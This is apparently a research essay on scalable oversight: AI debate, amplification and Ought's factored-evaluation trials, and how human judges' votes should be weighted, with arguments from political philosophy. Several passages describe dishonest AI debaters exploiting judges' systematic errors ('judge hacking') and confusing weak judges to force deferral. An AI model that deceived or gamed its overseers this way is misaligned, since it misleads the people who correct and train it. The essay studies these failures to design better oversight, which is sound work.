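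Another older technique, max-min preference training, trains a system to do as well as possible for whichever group of raters it serves worst. In the example, X scores 0.3 with its less persuaded group and Y scores 0.6, so Y wins. If the weak judges stay at 0.3 for both X and Y, the two tie, and Red no longer gains by being more convincing to the strong judges. The rule does not exclude deception either, since Z scores 0.65 with its less persuaded group and beats Y.

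If this rule sets both debaters' rewards, one side also no longer gains exactly what the other loses. With argument X, Red's worse group supports Red with probability 0.3, and Blue's worse group, the strong judges, supports Blue with probability 0.2. The two rewards add up to 0.5, whereas with argument Y they add up to 0.9. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he likes debate partly because it is a two-player zero-sum game, a type of game for which researchers have better algorithms. Developers could keep the game zero-sum by rewarding Red according to its worse group and giving Blue the remainder. Blue would then need to persuade only one of the groups, which resembles a veto against Red's answer.

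### When the human answer is wrong in a regular way

These calculations take each judge's chance of being persuaded as given. Separate theoretical work examines how many human errors a debate can tolerate. A 2025 post by Irving for UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from an ideal verifier M with access to a human oracle H. M works through a whole tree of arguments and asks H the questions at the ends of the branches. Running M in full is impractical, so debate is a way to reach M's answer while skipping most of the tree.

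Irving writes the oracle as H: X → ΔY, where H assigns each question in X a probability distribution over the answers in Y. People do not always give the same answer to a question, so M has to query H enough times to average out the noise. If people make systematic errors, repeating a question does not help, and M has to find different questions that avoid those errors.

The post treats human judgement as a single oracle, H. A 0.7 probability that H answers "yes" could describe one person who wavers or two groups who never change their minds. If the strong 70% of judges always answer "yes" to a question and the weak 30% always answer "no", M gets "no" 30% of the time when it samples one person at random, but only about 8% of the time when it samples eleven and takes the majority answer. Repeated sampling removes the weak judges' mistakes, but it removes their correct answers just as effectively,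 such as those a visa specialist might give on a question about visas.

Irving's proposal assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. In his version of debate, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may also mark a set of questions as unreliable and replace H's answers to them with anything he likes, provided that the set covers no more than a fraction ε of μ. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

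Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it about each question as it comes up. Sampling questions from μ would show whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff has to work out a great deal before the debate begins, which could be very hard.

Under this rule, when a minority in a pool of unequal judges is right and H is wrong, Bob can replace H's answer with the minority's, as long as such cases fit within ε. Alice then has to win without relying on the majority's mistake. The minority's correct answer can therefore enter the debate even though those judges gain no influence over what H reports.

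This protection can make Alice lose even when her claim is true. In the discussion under the post, one reader imagines a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Bob could overwrite all of the oracle's relevant answers, because its answers about that program are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle.

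The choice of μ matters as much as the size of ε. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally meet or the distribution that skilled debaters put to the judges, and Irving warns that the two can be extremely different. A judge who errs on 1% of ordinary questions could err on most of the questions in a real debate, because a dishonest debater will steer towards that 1%. An organiser who weights judges by their scores on ordinary test questions may therefore be using the wrong measure of accuracy. Developers can at least sample the questions that trained debaters put to judges and test each judge on those.

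Such a test still needs correct answers. A reply under the post proposes estimating ε with larger teams that have more expertise and time, where they can produce better answers. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. The resulting value depends on what keeps the system competitive, so it provides no independent evidence that the judges' true error rate is below ε.

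UK AISI's safety case sketch adds the simpler measures of finding the right number and type of judges and letting debaters block kinds of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. It also excludes questions involving value judgements from the system's work, which removes one source of persistent disagreement.

Pooling answers at the ends of the branches can produce a result that most judges reject, even when every judge is consistent. Irving raised the general problem in the Future of Life Institute interview. In the vacation debate, the traveller can go to Bali only if the passport arrives in time and the flight is affordable. One judge believes both, a second believes only that the passport will arrive, and a third believes only that the flight is affordable. Two of the three therefore reject Bali, even though each condition has a two-to-one majority. The panel will accept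 Bali if it votes on each condition separately and reject it if it votes on the destination.

Irving saw a related choice between voting on a debate's outcome and letting each person think the question through before anyone votes. Voting first can produce inconsistent results of this kind, while reflection can end disastrously if the organisers pick the wrong person. He expected some mixture of the two but did not know what it would look like. If people disagree too much about a question, he wanted a debater to be able to win by admitting that nobody knows the answer yet.

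### How few judgements a debate needs

How much each human answer matters depends partly on how many answers a debate uses. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read to decide a debate correctly. These bits can come from the question's input or the debate transcript. The transcript can be very long, because the measure counts only what the verifier reads.

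Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose the debate concerns the output of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads Bob's choice, the output Alice gave for that gate and the gate's two inputs. If Alice's answer is false, a competent Bob can always find a false step that led to it, as in the debate over counting primes.

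For a circuit with m gates, the verifier needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. It uses 20 of those bits only to find where to look, and checks only the other three. When an answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the verifier must read at least log₂ n bits. The main theorem shows that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, a class the researchers identify as PSPACE/poly.

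These results apply to a verifier who never misreads a bit or misapplies a rule, facing debaters of unlimited ability. They don't address how many judges a debate should have. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) similarly simplifies human judgement to a function that returns one fixed yes-or-no answer to each question, and it looks for protocols that consult this function as few times as possible. Neither framework distinguishes between judges.

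With real judges, using fewer queries can help or hurt. An organiser who needs only one human judgement at the end of a long debate has the resources to ask seven people for it. If the organiser asks only one person, that person's answer settles the whole debate, and no later question can correct it. A weak judge who does 30% of the judging would then decide 30% of the debates alone. The debaters also choose which step reaches the judge, so a dishonest Alice can put her false step where she expects the judge to miss it. Pointing to that step does not help Bob if the judge misjudges it.

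### Juries against judge hacking

Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for debaters learning to win by exploiting judges' errors. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. A larger jury does not help if the jurors share a bias.

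Diversity among judges can reduce the number of false claims that work for a dishonest debater. Suppose the debater can choose among 1,000 false claims and each judge would accept 100 of them. Against one judge, 100 of these claims work. Against a majority vote of three judges whose errors are unrelated, about 28 work. If all three judges make the same errors, 100 still work.

Even the jury with unrelated errors is not safe. Its average error rate has fallen from 10% to 2.8%, but a debater that can find just one of the 28 claims that still fool it will win every time. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors consider the worst case over all the claims an adversary could reach to be crucial. Giving each judge a veto would reduce the 28 claims to about one.

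Shared errors are a realistic worry for juries of AI models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared automated graders and found that a three-model jury gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases where another model was confidently wrong. Carro and colleagues' tests of juries gave mixed results. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how well jurors' confidence matches their accuracy, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether people and AI models should serve together.

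A weaker judge can be worth adding to such a jury if it makes different mistakes from the other judges. Suppose two judges each accept 10% of the false claims, with unrelated errors, and the organiser has one more seat to fill. A third judge who accepts exactly the same claims as the first would look just as accurate on a test, but those two would always vote together, so the majority would accept 10% of the false claims. With a weaker third judge who accepts 25% of them, but whose errors are unrelated to the others', the majority would accept only 5.5%.

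## How amplification lets one person's answer be set aside

Judges on a panel all rule on the same debate, so an organiser can count their verdicts. In amplification, each person answers a different question, and an answer matters only if the person who asked for it uses it.

### A tree filled by one person

Paul Christiano described an idealised form of amplification in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it the best way he knew to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

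Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, explains that the copies could get work done if Hugh answers the questions he can and splits up the rest. If he passed every question on unchanged, the chain would never end. To prove a conjecture, he might ask for proofs of three smaller results, A, B and C. The copy working on A may split it again. Each copy sends back a proof, a disproof or a message that it made no progress, and the copy above works out what follows.

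In HCH, copies of the same person fill every position, so no contributor is weaker than another, but the quality of the whole still depends on who that person is. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, writes the scheme as HCH(h, t), where h is the human and t is the time each copy has to think. Christiano began his answer with "Depends on the human", then guessed that ten levels, with a day and ten queries for each person, might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity.

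If different people fill the positions in the tree, the result also depends on who has which position. Hugh is overruling himself when he ignores a copy's answer, but if he ignores somebody else's, the person higher in the tree prevails, whether or not that person is the better judge. Mixed trees also have an advantage, because copies of Hugh share all his blind spots and other people may not.

### Who frames, who answers and who combines

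Suppose Ana is choosing between Alaska and Bali for a traveller who has no passport. She asks Ben whether a passport can arrive in time for Bali. Ben asks Cleo whether there is a faster passport service. Cleo replies that there is one that takes two weeks, but only for applicants with a birth certificate. Ben tells Ana that the passport can arrive in time. Ana knows that this traveller has lost their birth certificate, but she never hears that the faster service requires one, so she chooses Bali.

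Everyone followed the protocol, which required Cleo to answer Ben's question but did not require Ben to use her answer, pass on the condition or tell her what he had done with it. Cleo took part, but her warning got no response and had no effect on the choice.

Ben had already limited what Cleo could contribute by how he framed the question. She could not have mentioned the certificate if he had asked for a yes or a no, but she would probably have mentioned it first if he had asked what might delay a passport. Ana has the most influence of the three because whatever she writes becomes the final answer.

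A point made far down the tree reaches the final answer only if every person who combines answers above it keeps it. If each of them independently keeps it four times out of five, it reaches the final answer 51% of the time from three levels down and 26% from six. On a panel, an organiser can work out from the voting weights whether a judge's vote can ever change the result, but a tree has no such weights when people are free to use or ignore what they receive. A weak judge near the top can easily have more influence than several strong ones below.

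### When every subanswer has to be right

An organiser could require people to use every answer they receive, but then one bad answer can spoil the whole. Suppose the main answer is right only when ten subanswers are all right, and the contributors err independently. If each is right 95% of the time, the whole is right with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If one of the ten is right only 60% of the time, the probability falls to

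0.95⁹ × 0.6 ≈ 0.38.

One weaker contributor therefore lowers accuracy by 22 percentage points. The same person would do much less damage on a voting panel. Three judges who are each right 95% of the time reach a correct majority in 99.3% of debates, and replacing one of them with a judge who is right 60% of the time lowers this to 96.0%.

A designer who does this calculation has a strong reason to screen weaker people out, whatever the ethical objections. But the loss depends on which question the weaker person gets. The visa specialist from the earlier panel was right 60% of the time overall but 90% of the time on visas. When that specialist answers a visa question, the whole answer is right about 57% of the time, so matching people to questions recovers most of the loss.

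### Ought's trials with several contributors

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people could solve problems piecemeal like this. It called the general idea factored cognition, which means splitting a thinking task into pieces that people can complete without knowing the whole.

Ought (2018) reported two early trials. In the first, seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer reading comprehension questions from a US college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, and they finished only a few questions.

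In the second trial, called Relay, 98 people signed up to take turns working on mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes, then passed notes and code to the next person. They solved 4 of 40 puzzles. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles even on their own, so Ought could not easily tell whether splitting the work had caused the failures. Earlier participants also introduced bugs, which later ones had little time to find.

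A later account, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, concludes that the method was less efficient than one person working alone. It does not settle whether this was due to the puzzles, the make-up of the teams or the software. One participant recalls opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. This participant made the most progress when an earlier contributor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. How much a person could contribute depended on what the previous person had left them as well as their own ability.

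In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers, which it called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who can read at most 650 characters and must decide which of two experts is telling the truth about a music review. The judge can ask up to six questions. The experts give competing answers to each question, and another judge has to choose between them in the same way. One tree of questions ran for more than two months, with 22 participants and 42 subquestions, and never produced a final answer. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method works reliably.

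Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports the largest trial, which used claims about film reviews. An expert read a review, wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for it from subclaims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge then saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

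Ought rejected a claim if even one step failed. To decide whether a step passed, the researchers ranked the judges' estimates, took the one at a chosen percentile and compared it with a threshold. The choice of percentile largely determines whether a lone doubter can make a step fail. Suppose seven judges give a step 15%, 70%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. The table shows what would happen to this invented step under three of Ought's settings, along with the results Ought obtained with each.

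| Percentile and threshold | The invented step | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, 29% | Fails | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile, 50% | Passes | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median, 75% | Passes | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Under the first setting, the judge who said 15% defeats the claim despite six colleagues who disagree. Under the other two, that judge's estimate doesn't affect this step. Each argument received about 32 judgments on average, so under the first setting many people could each block it.

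The setting that gave lone doubters the most power was also the most accurate of the three. The judges tended to believe claims, including false ones, so giving more weight to the most sceptical judges corrected a shared error. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data, and small changes to the settings changed the results considerably. Ought also reported results by setting, not by judge, so readers can't tell whether the doubters were weaker or stronger than the other judges.

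UK AISI has since called on researchers to test oversight protocols with people where language models cannot yet carry them out. It suggests starting with small trials to work out how to design such studies.

### The question nobody thinks to ask

All of these trials depended on somebody asking the right questions. The biased job assessment that Irving described in the Future of Life Institute interview is based on a social science experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Résumés with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

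Suppose Ana is now assessing an applicant and asks Ben only about work experience. Ben may suspect that she reads the same experience more favourably under some names than others, but she has not asked about that, and if he adds a warning, she can drop it as irrelevant. Irving says that the human's decomposition "has to be complete", and he has little confidence that training could make people reliable at this. He reports that Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on the Ought trials, lean towards asking first how best to make the decision. Ana might, for example, start by asking what usually goes wrong when people assess applicants. Ben could raise the problem of names and influence how she splits the question, although she could still ignore him.

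Irving expects a person to split a question into perhaps two to ten parts, whereas a debater can make any statement, including one about bias. But a debater gains from mentioning the bias only if doing so helps win the verdict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that a judge who welcomes statements that reinforce an ethical bias could make debates more biased than the judge alone.

Irving suggests that the organisers submit one résumé under two names and check whether the verdict changes. This test does not require anyone to know how good the applicant is. If a debater can win by using the name to make the applicant seem worse, debate has failed. Organisers could run the same test on an amplification tree and find the level at which the two sets of answers first differ.

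### Making an answer harder to drop

One possible remedy is to make people record why they rejected or left out an answer. Ben would have to explain why he omitted the birth certificate, and Ana could read his explanation. Cleo would get a response to her point, but she would have no power over the result. Ought's film trial did not test this. Its judges wrote an explanation with every estimate, but they did not have to reply to each other's explanations, and only the estimates determined whether a claim passed.

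Duplicate branches, in which several people answer the same subquestion and vote, protect the overall answer from one person's mistake. The table shows the effect on the ten-part question, assuming independent errors and simple majority voting.

| Who answers the ten subquestions | Chance that the whole is right |
|---|---|
| One person each, all at 0.95 | 60% |
| One person each, nine at 0.95 and one at 0.6 | 38% |
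| As above, but three people at 0.6 share the weak branch | 41% |
| As above, but two people at 0.95 join the weaker person | 60% |
| Three people on every branch, all at 0.95 except one at 0.6 | 90% |

Adding two strong colleagues to the weak branch restores the original accuracy without excluding anyone. The weaker person's vote still decides the branch whenever the two colleagues disagree, which happens 9.5% of the time. This requires two extra answers, or twenty if the organiser triples every branch.

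In the film trial, Ought tried duplication by giving each step to several judges. The judges disagreed so much that the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined their estimates. Duplicating only the lower branches would not have helped Cleo, since Ben could have dropped the same condition from three answers as easily as from one. To guard against that, an organiser would need several people to combine the answers separately.

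Someone could also challenge the way a person combined the answers. In the film trial, the second expert could object to the step from the subclaims to the main claim, but only by quoting the review. In one argument, the subclaims showed that a reviewer was glad a banned film was spreading and that the film had a political message. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad its political message was spreading. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history, but no quotation could state the gap in the reasoning, and the judges missed it. Ought found that overlooked gaps in the evidence contributed to eight of the nine cases in which its judges accepted a false claim under one setting. It proposed letting objectors make their own claims, with supporting evidence, but had not tried this when it published the results.

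Cleo would be well placed to challenge Ben's summary if she could see it. Ought deliberately kept its judges from seeing other parts of an argument, and it discarded judgments from people who said they had seen them. If Cleo sees only her own question, Ben's answer and the words he used to reach it, she can object that he left out her condition and still know nothing about the vacation.

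## Arguments over whether weaker judges should have an equal say

There may be reasons to keep equal votes even when they would make a panel less accurate. Most of the arguments come from political philosophy, where writers have long disputed whether people who know more should have more votes. Those arguments concern citizens and laws, and not all of them apply to a judge in a training run.

### Superjudges and the cost of a wrong verdict

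The judge's verdict is also the debaters' training reward, so a judge who falls for a misleading argument makes them more likely to use it again. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier, which would improve on a strong judge's reasoning but magnify a weak judge's biases. Anyone who wants the trained system to be reliable therefore has a reason to limit weak judges' influence.

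Irving and Askell model their remedy on Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found that some amateurs forecast world events much better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, so luck is unlikely to explain their success. Their skill came from particular methods and improved with practice and teamwork. Brief training in probability also made ordinary forecasters more accurate one to two years later. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

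Training weaker judges is the easiest of these to reconcile with an equal say. If training raised both weaker judges on the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8, the most accurate weights would let any two judges outvote the third. All three would then have equal influence, and the panel's accuracy would rise from 0.900 to 0.928.

Irving and Askell also consider giving better judges more weight or a supervisory role, and removing people who provide poor data. A removed judge is no longer included at all. A weaker judge under a supervisor might lose the final decision but still get a response, if the supervisor reads and answers the judge's reasons.

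All of these measures require a way to tell good judges from bad ones. Organisers could compare judges with each other, with people who had longer to think, or with known experts. Irving and Askell warn that good filters may not exist, and that any filter needs careful scrutiny in case it biases the choice of judges. They also do not know whether someone who judges well in one field will judge well in another.

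In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the political philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent rule by anyone who holds political power over them, and concludes that the vote should usually go only to sufficiently competent citizens. In one respect his premise fits debate judges better than it fits voters. Voters have to live under the governments they choose, but a judge may suffer nothing from a careless verdict, even though a few thousand judges could shape a system whose answers reach millions of people who never judged a debate.

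### Why knowing more may not justify more votes

Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the argument for it in three premises:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows those answers.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others. He rejects the third premise, that this knowledge entitles them to rule, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than the patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

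Estlund's own premise is that political power needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Mistaken views can qualify, but some views do not, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others. Even if an elite knows best, people with qualified views disagree about who belongs to it, so nobody can justify its extra power to all of them.

Estlund thinks democratic decisions have authority because democracy does better than chance and is the most accurate procedure that all qualified views could accept. He allows that more accurate procedures may exist. He does not rest the case on fairness alone, because a coin toss would then be good enough, since it gives everyone equal influence by giving no one any. He compares democracy with a jury trial, whose verdict the jailer must respect even if the jury got it wrong.

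Estlund argues in *Reply to Commentators* (2009) that giving some people extra votes needs more justification than majority rule. Under majority rule, people with one vote each outvote the losers. If some people get extra votes, the rest can ask "why them and not me?" The answer will be that they passed a test or hold a credential, and people who do tend to share other traits as well. At one time, for instance, American college graduates were overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian. Estlund thinks people can reasonably suspect such a bias even if nobody has found it. Otherwise, he says, they would have no good objection to a literacy test for voters that showed no measurable racial effect. He admits that he has no further argument to offer here. Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed* (2018) that concern for fair procedure does not lead to equal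 votes for everyone, and that some forms of epistocracy would not harm disadvantaged groups.

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens make the suspicion more precise with a medical comparison. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may be at higher risk than people who don't, because people usually take them when their risk is high. In the same way, knowledge may improve anyone's judgement even though the people who acquire it are worse judges on average.

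Suppose 100 people apply to judge debates about travel documents, and half of them are frequent travellers. Without training in logic, the frequent travellers are right 60% of the time, because they assume everyone's documents are as easy to get as their own. The others are right 75% of the time without it. The training adds five percentage points to anyone's accuracy, and 40 of the frequent travellers have had it, but only 10 of the others. An organiser who selects judges with a logic test gets 50 people who are right 68% of the time on average. The 50 who fail the test would have been right 72% of the time.

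Nobody can detect this reversal without a direct measure of who is right. Debate organisers are better placed than governments to get one, since they can test applicants on debates with known answers instead of giving them a logic test. However, they then have to assume that the judges who do best on the test will also do best on questions that nobody can yet answer.

Estlund's argument also applies less to the judges than to the people the trained system will affect. He is writing about states, which command and coerce. Paid judges have agreed to the terms and can leave, so giving their judgments a low weight does not put them under anyone's rule. The people affected have not agreed to any terms. They can ignore a system that only suggests vacations, but if a government uses it to decide who receives benefits, they can demand a justification for the choice of judges, just as citizens can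 for a voting rule.

### Losing every vote

A judge with an equal vote may still never win. Political philosophers call a group that always loses under majority rule a persistent minority. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification) argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that creating persistent minorities weakens a democracy's legitimate authority.

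The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy traces this kind of argument for an equal say to three ideas: everyone's interests matter equally, people have fallible and biased views of their own and others' interests, and people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals. When people disagree about how to run their shared society, only an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all recognise. A group that never wins may reasonably doubt that it is being treated as an equal.

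Estlund denies that repeated defeat is unfair in itself. He grants that it is frustrating, but asks whether a theocratic or authoritarian faction has a grievance merely because it keeps losing. If the laws treat a minority unjustly, he thinks the fault lies in the laws, and he sees no reason to give the minority more influence if that would not improve them. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that this kind of reasoning overlooks the power of numbers, which leaves a persistent minority with less power even when every vote counts equally.

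Suppose ten friends take a vacation together every year. Seven prefer Bali and three prefer Alaska. If they vote each year, they will go to Bali every time, and the other three will pay as much as everyone else without ever going where they want. Thomas Christiano thinks the procedure fails those three. Estlund could object only to the result, but that unfair division of vacations would be reason enough to change how they choose. If they instead drew one friend by lot each year to pick the destination, they would go to Alaska three years in ten on average.

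The case is different when judges rule on matters of fact. If three judges in ten always lose because they are wrong, the panel is working as intended. If they lose although they are right, the panel is inaccurate and the organisers should find out why. Losing is not in itself unfair to them in either case. A judge model trained on pooled verdicts would learn the same 70–30 split whether the three were wrong, were right or simply had different tastes.

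In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), Christiano says that equal votes particularly suit groups whose members have equal stakes in the decision. Hired judges often have no stake in a debate about someone else's vacation. His argument therefore supports an equal say for the people the system will affect, and organisers could apply it by recruiting judges from among them. Some disagreements don't need a vote. An assistant can ask travellers whether they mind the cold, then recommend Alaska to some and Bali to others.

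### Discounted testimony

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes a speaker less than the speaker deserves because of a prejudice about that kind of person. People can suffer this wrong whatever their voting power. Her argument assumes that a speaker can deserve a certain degree of belief, and that withholding it out of prejudice wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things. The listener also misses whatever the speaker could have told them.

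Giving a judge an accurate weight is not a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. If a judge is right 60% of the time and the organisers weight that judge accordingly, they believe the judge exactly as much as the record justifies. They would commit this injustice if they marked down a judge's reasons because of a foreign accent. They may also ignore a low-scoring judge on the one subject that judge knows well. This is a testimonial injustice only if prejudice causes it, but the panel loses the same information either way.

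Her argument is strongest on uptake. In the debate over Alaska and Bali, the judge who asked about the lost birth certificate had too little weight to change any result. The judge's test score measured how often her verdicts were right, not whether this question was a good one. Somebody had to answer the question to find that out. Giving her more influence would have meant giving the top scorer less, whereas answering her would have used only one of the debaters' turns.

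In Estlund's account of binding law, the losing side also gets an answer to its objections. *Democratic Authority* gives the example of a citizen who has to pay an unjust tax. The law still binds him, but it comes from a system in which his objections "were aired and answered". Organisers who give judges unequal votes to improve accuracy can likewise require the debaters to answer every judge.

### Whether a question is one of fact, and who decides

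Weighting judges by their accuracy suits questions of fact, such as whether an expedited passport takes two weeks, but not questions of taste, such as whether Alaska's scenery makes up for the cold.

Many questions mix facts and values, and Irving and Askell doubt that anyone can cleanly separate them when building a model. They cite research by Buolamwini and Gebru on commercial software that classifies people by gender. Several programs had a 1% error rate on white men but failed on black women up to 34% of the time. A system that relied on such software to apply a rule about gender would apply it unequally, even if everyone agreed with the rule.

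Calling a question factual does not settle who should have more say over it either. Estlund assumes that there are truths about justice and still denies that the people who know them should rule. It matters more whether organisers can show the people affected, on terms they could accept, that certain judges tend to be right. For questions about passport times, organisers can check the judges' past verdicts, but people who disagree about justice would also disagree about which verdicts were correct.

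Somebody also has to decide which questions are factual and which are about values. "Is Bali too hot in January?" can be mistaken for a purely factual question, although "too hot" depends on the traveller. If the superjudges classify the questions, they set the limits of their own authority. Treating a factual question as one of value lowers accuracy, and organisers can measure the loss on debates with known answers. The opposite mistake is harder to notice because the organisers' own values may determine which answers they count as correct. Judges with other values then get low scores, which seem to justify ignoring them. This is a reason to let any judge challenge the label "factual" and to settle the dispute by an equal vote.

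Evidence can help to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. Irving and Askell cite work that traces political disagreements to the different weights people give to basic moral considerations, which may help to predict where people will keep disagreeing. Organisers could also give the judges more time and information. If the judges converge, the dispute was probably about facts. If they don't, they may have different values, or some of them may be making a mistake that more information does not correct.

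### Reflecting first or voting first

Organisers who combine debate and voting must choose an order. Each person could reflect with the help of their own debate and then vote, or everyone could vote on the winner of a single debate. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving calls this a "commutativity question", meaning that the two orders may give different results.

Voting first can produce inconsistent results, as it did when the panel voted separately on the passport and the flight to Bali. This also affects how debaters learn to argue. Suppose a town will build a flood wall only if two claims are true: the river will flood within twenty years (A), and a wall would be worth its cost if the river did flood in that time (B). Three judges vote as follows.

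| Judge | A: the river will flood | B: a wall would be worth its cost | A and B: build the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. Because of it, the form of a debate can determine who wins. Suppose Red argues for the wall and Blue argues against it. If the judges vote on the wall, Blue wins 2–1. If the debate narrows to the claim Blue most wants to dispute, Blue has to attack either A or B and loses 2–1 either way. Training would teach Red to narrow such debates and Blue to keep them broad.

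Separating facts from values does not solve the problem. A is a question of fact, and B is largely one of value. Suppose one of the three judges is a hydrologist, and the organisers let the hydrologist decide A alone but give all three judges an equal vote on B. The town gets a wall if the hydrologist is the first or second judge, even though most of the panel opposes it.

Reflecting first does not always solve the problem either, because the three judges may still hold these views afterward. If they then vote on all three claims, the same pattern appears. They can avoid it by voting only on the wall, but then no particular reason for the town's decision has majority support.

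Separate reflection also has drawbacks. A thousand judges would need a thousand debates instead of one. Irving also accepts that someone who reflects for a long time may reach a terrible conclusion, and says he would not trust the process if the result was that people should lock in their present values. Weaker judges may be at particular risk, since debate could magnify their biases and no colleague would be there to notice. But debaters in a separate debate have to persuade that one judge, which gives them a reason to answer the judge's questions.

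One way to combine the two orders is for each judge to question the debaters separately, and then for everyone to read all the answers before a single vote. The judge who asked about the birth certificate would get a reply, and her colleagues would see it. They would also see any false reply that had fooled her.

### When judges disagree too much

Irving would avoid these problems by letting the system answer that nobody knows yet. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that a system could choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or hand the question back to people for more deliberation. Irving and Askell think that inaction is usually safe in the long term, because it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system. The exception they give is a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately steer left or right. Irving believes that humanity's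 choices about its direction are not like the driver's, but he calls this "a very strong assumption".

Letting a panel defer when its judges disagree changes which judges have influence. Suppose the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 answers only if all three judges agree, and that they err independently. It then answers 34% of questions and gets 95% of those right. In 58% of debates, each weaker judge's vote decides whether the panel answers or defers, compared with 52% for the strong judge. The two weaker judges, who have no influence under the most accurate weights, therefore have more influence than the strong one, but neither can single-handedly make the panel accept a wrong answer. However, the panel leaves about two-thirds of questions unanswered, and the strong judge had the right answer to 87% of those.

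Deferring also favours existing arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rules requiring unanimity or a large majority tend to have this effect, and Estlund objects to giving any individual a veto because it protects the status quo even when the proposed change is more just. If the panel defers on the flood wall, the town has no wall, so people beside the river bear the risk while taxpayers on the hill keep their money. The second and third judges, who voted against the wall, get the result they wanted for as long as the question stays open.

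Delay protects a persistent minority if the majority wants to do something that would harm them. But if the existing arrangement harms them, as when employers favour applicants with white-sounding names, delay prolongs the harm.

Debaters could also learn to exploit the option of saying "we do not know". If that answer can win whenever the judges disagree, a debater with a weak case has a reason to make them disagree, and the easiest way may be to confuse the weakest judge. Organisers could check for this by including questions with known answers that the panel normally gets right, and could penalise debaters who claim ignorance on them.

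Delay may also fail if other people don't wait. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Irving for the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that Irving's assumption depends on successful coordination, and Irving agreed. If one company leaves a question open, a competitor that acts on its own answer decides the question for both companies.

Organisers can limit these drawbacks by settling in advance how long a deferral lasts, what happens in the meantime and who decides if the judges still disagree. The town could set a date for a final vote on the wall, and this year clear its drains and buy sandbags, which even a judge who doubts the flood might accept. The people beside the river have the strongest claim to a say in that date, since they have the most to lose by waiting.

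## Experiments with human judges

Answering a judge's questions treats the judge with respect and may also make the verdict more accurate. The earliest evidence for this comes from two informal OpenAI debates. A judge who had little contact with the debaters chose the liar, while a judge who could ask questions throughout did not. Later studies used far more people and measured judges' accuracy, but not how much each judge's verdict counted.

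### A judge who could ask questions

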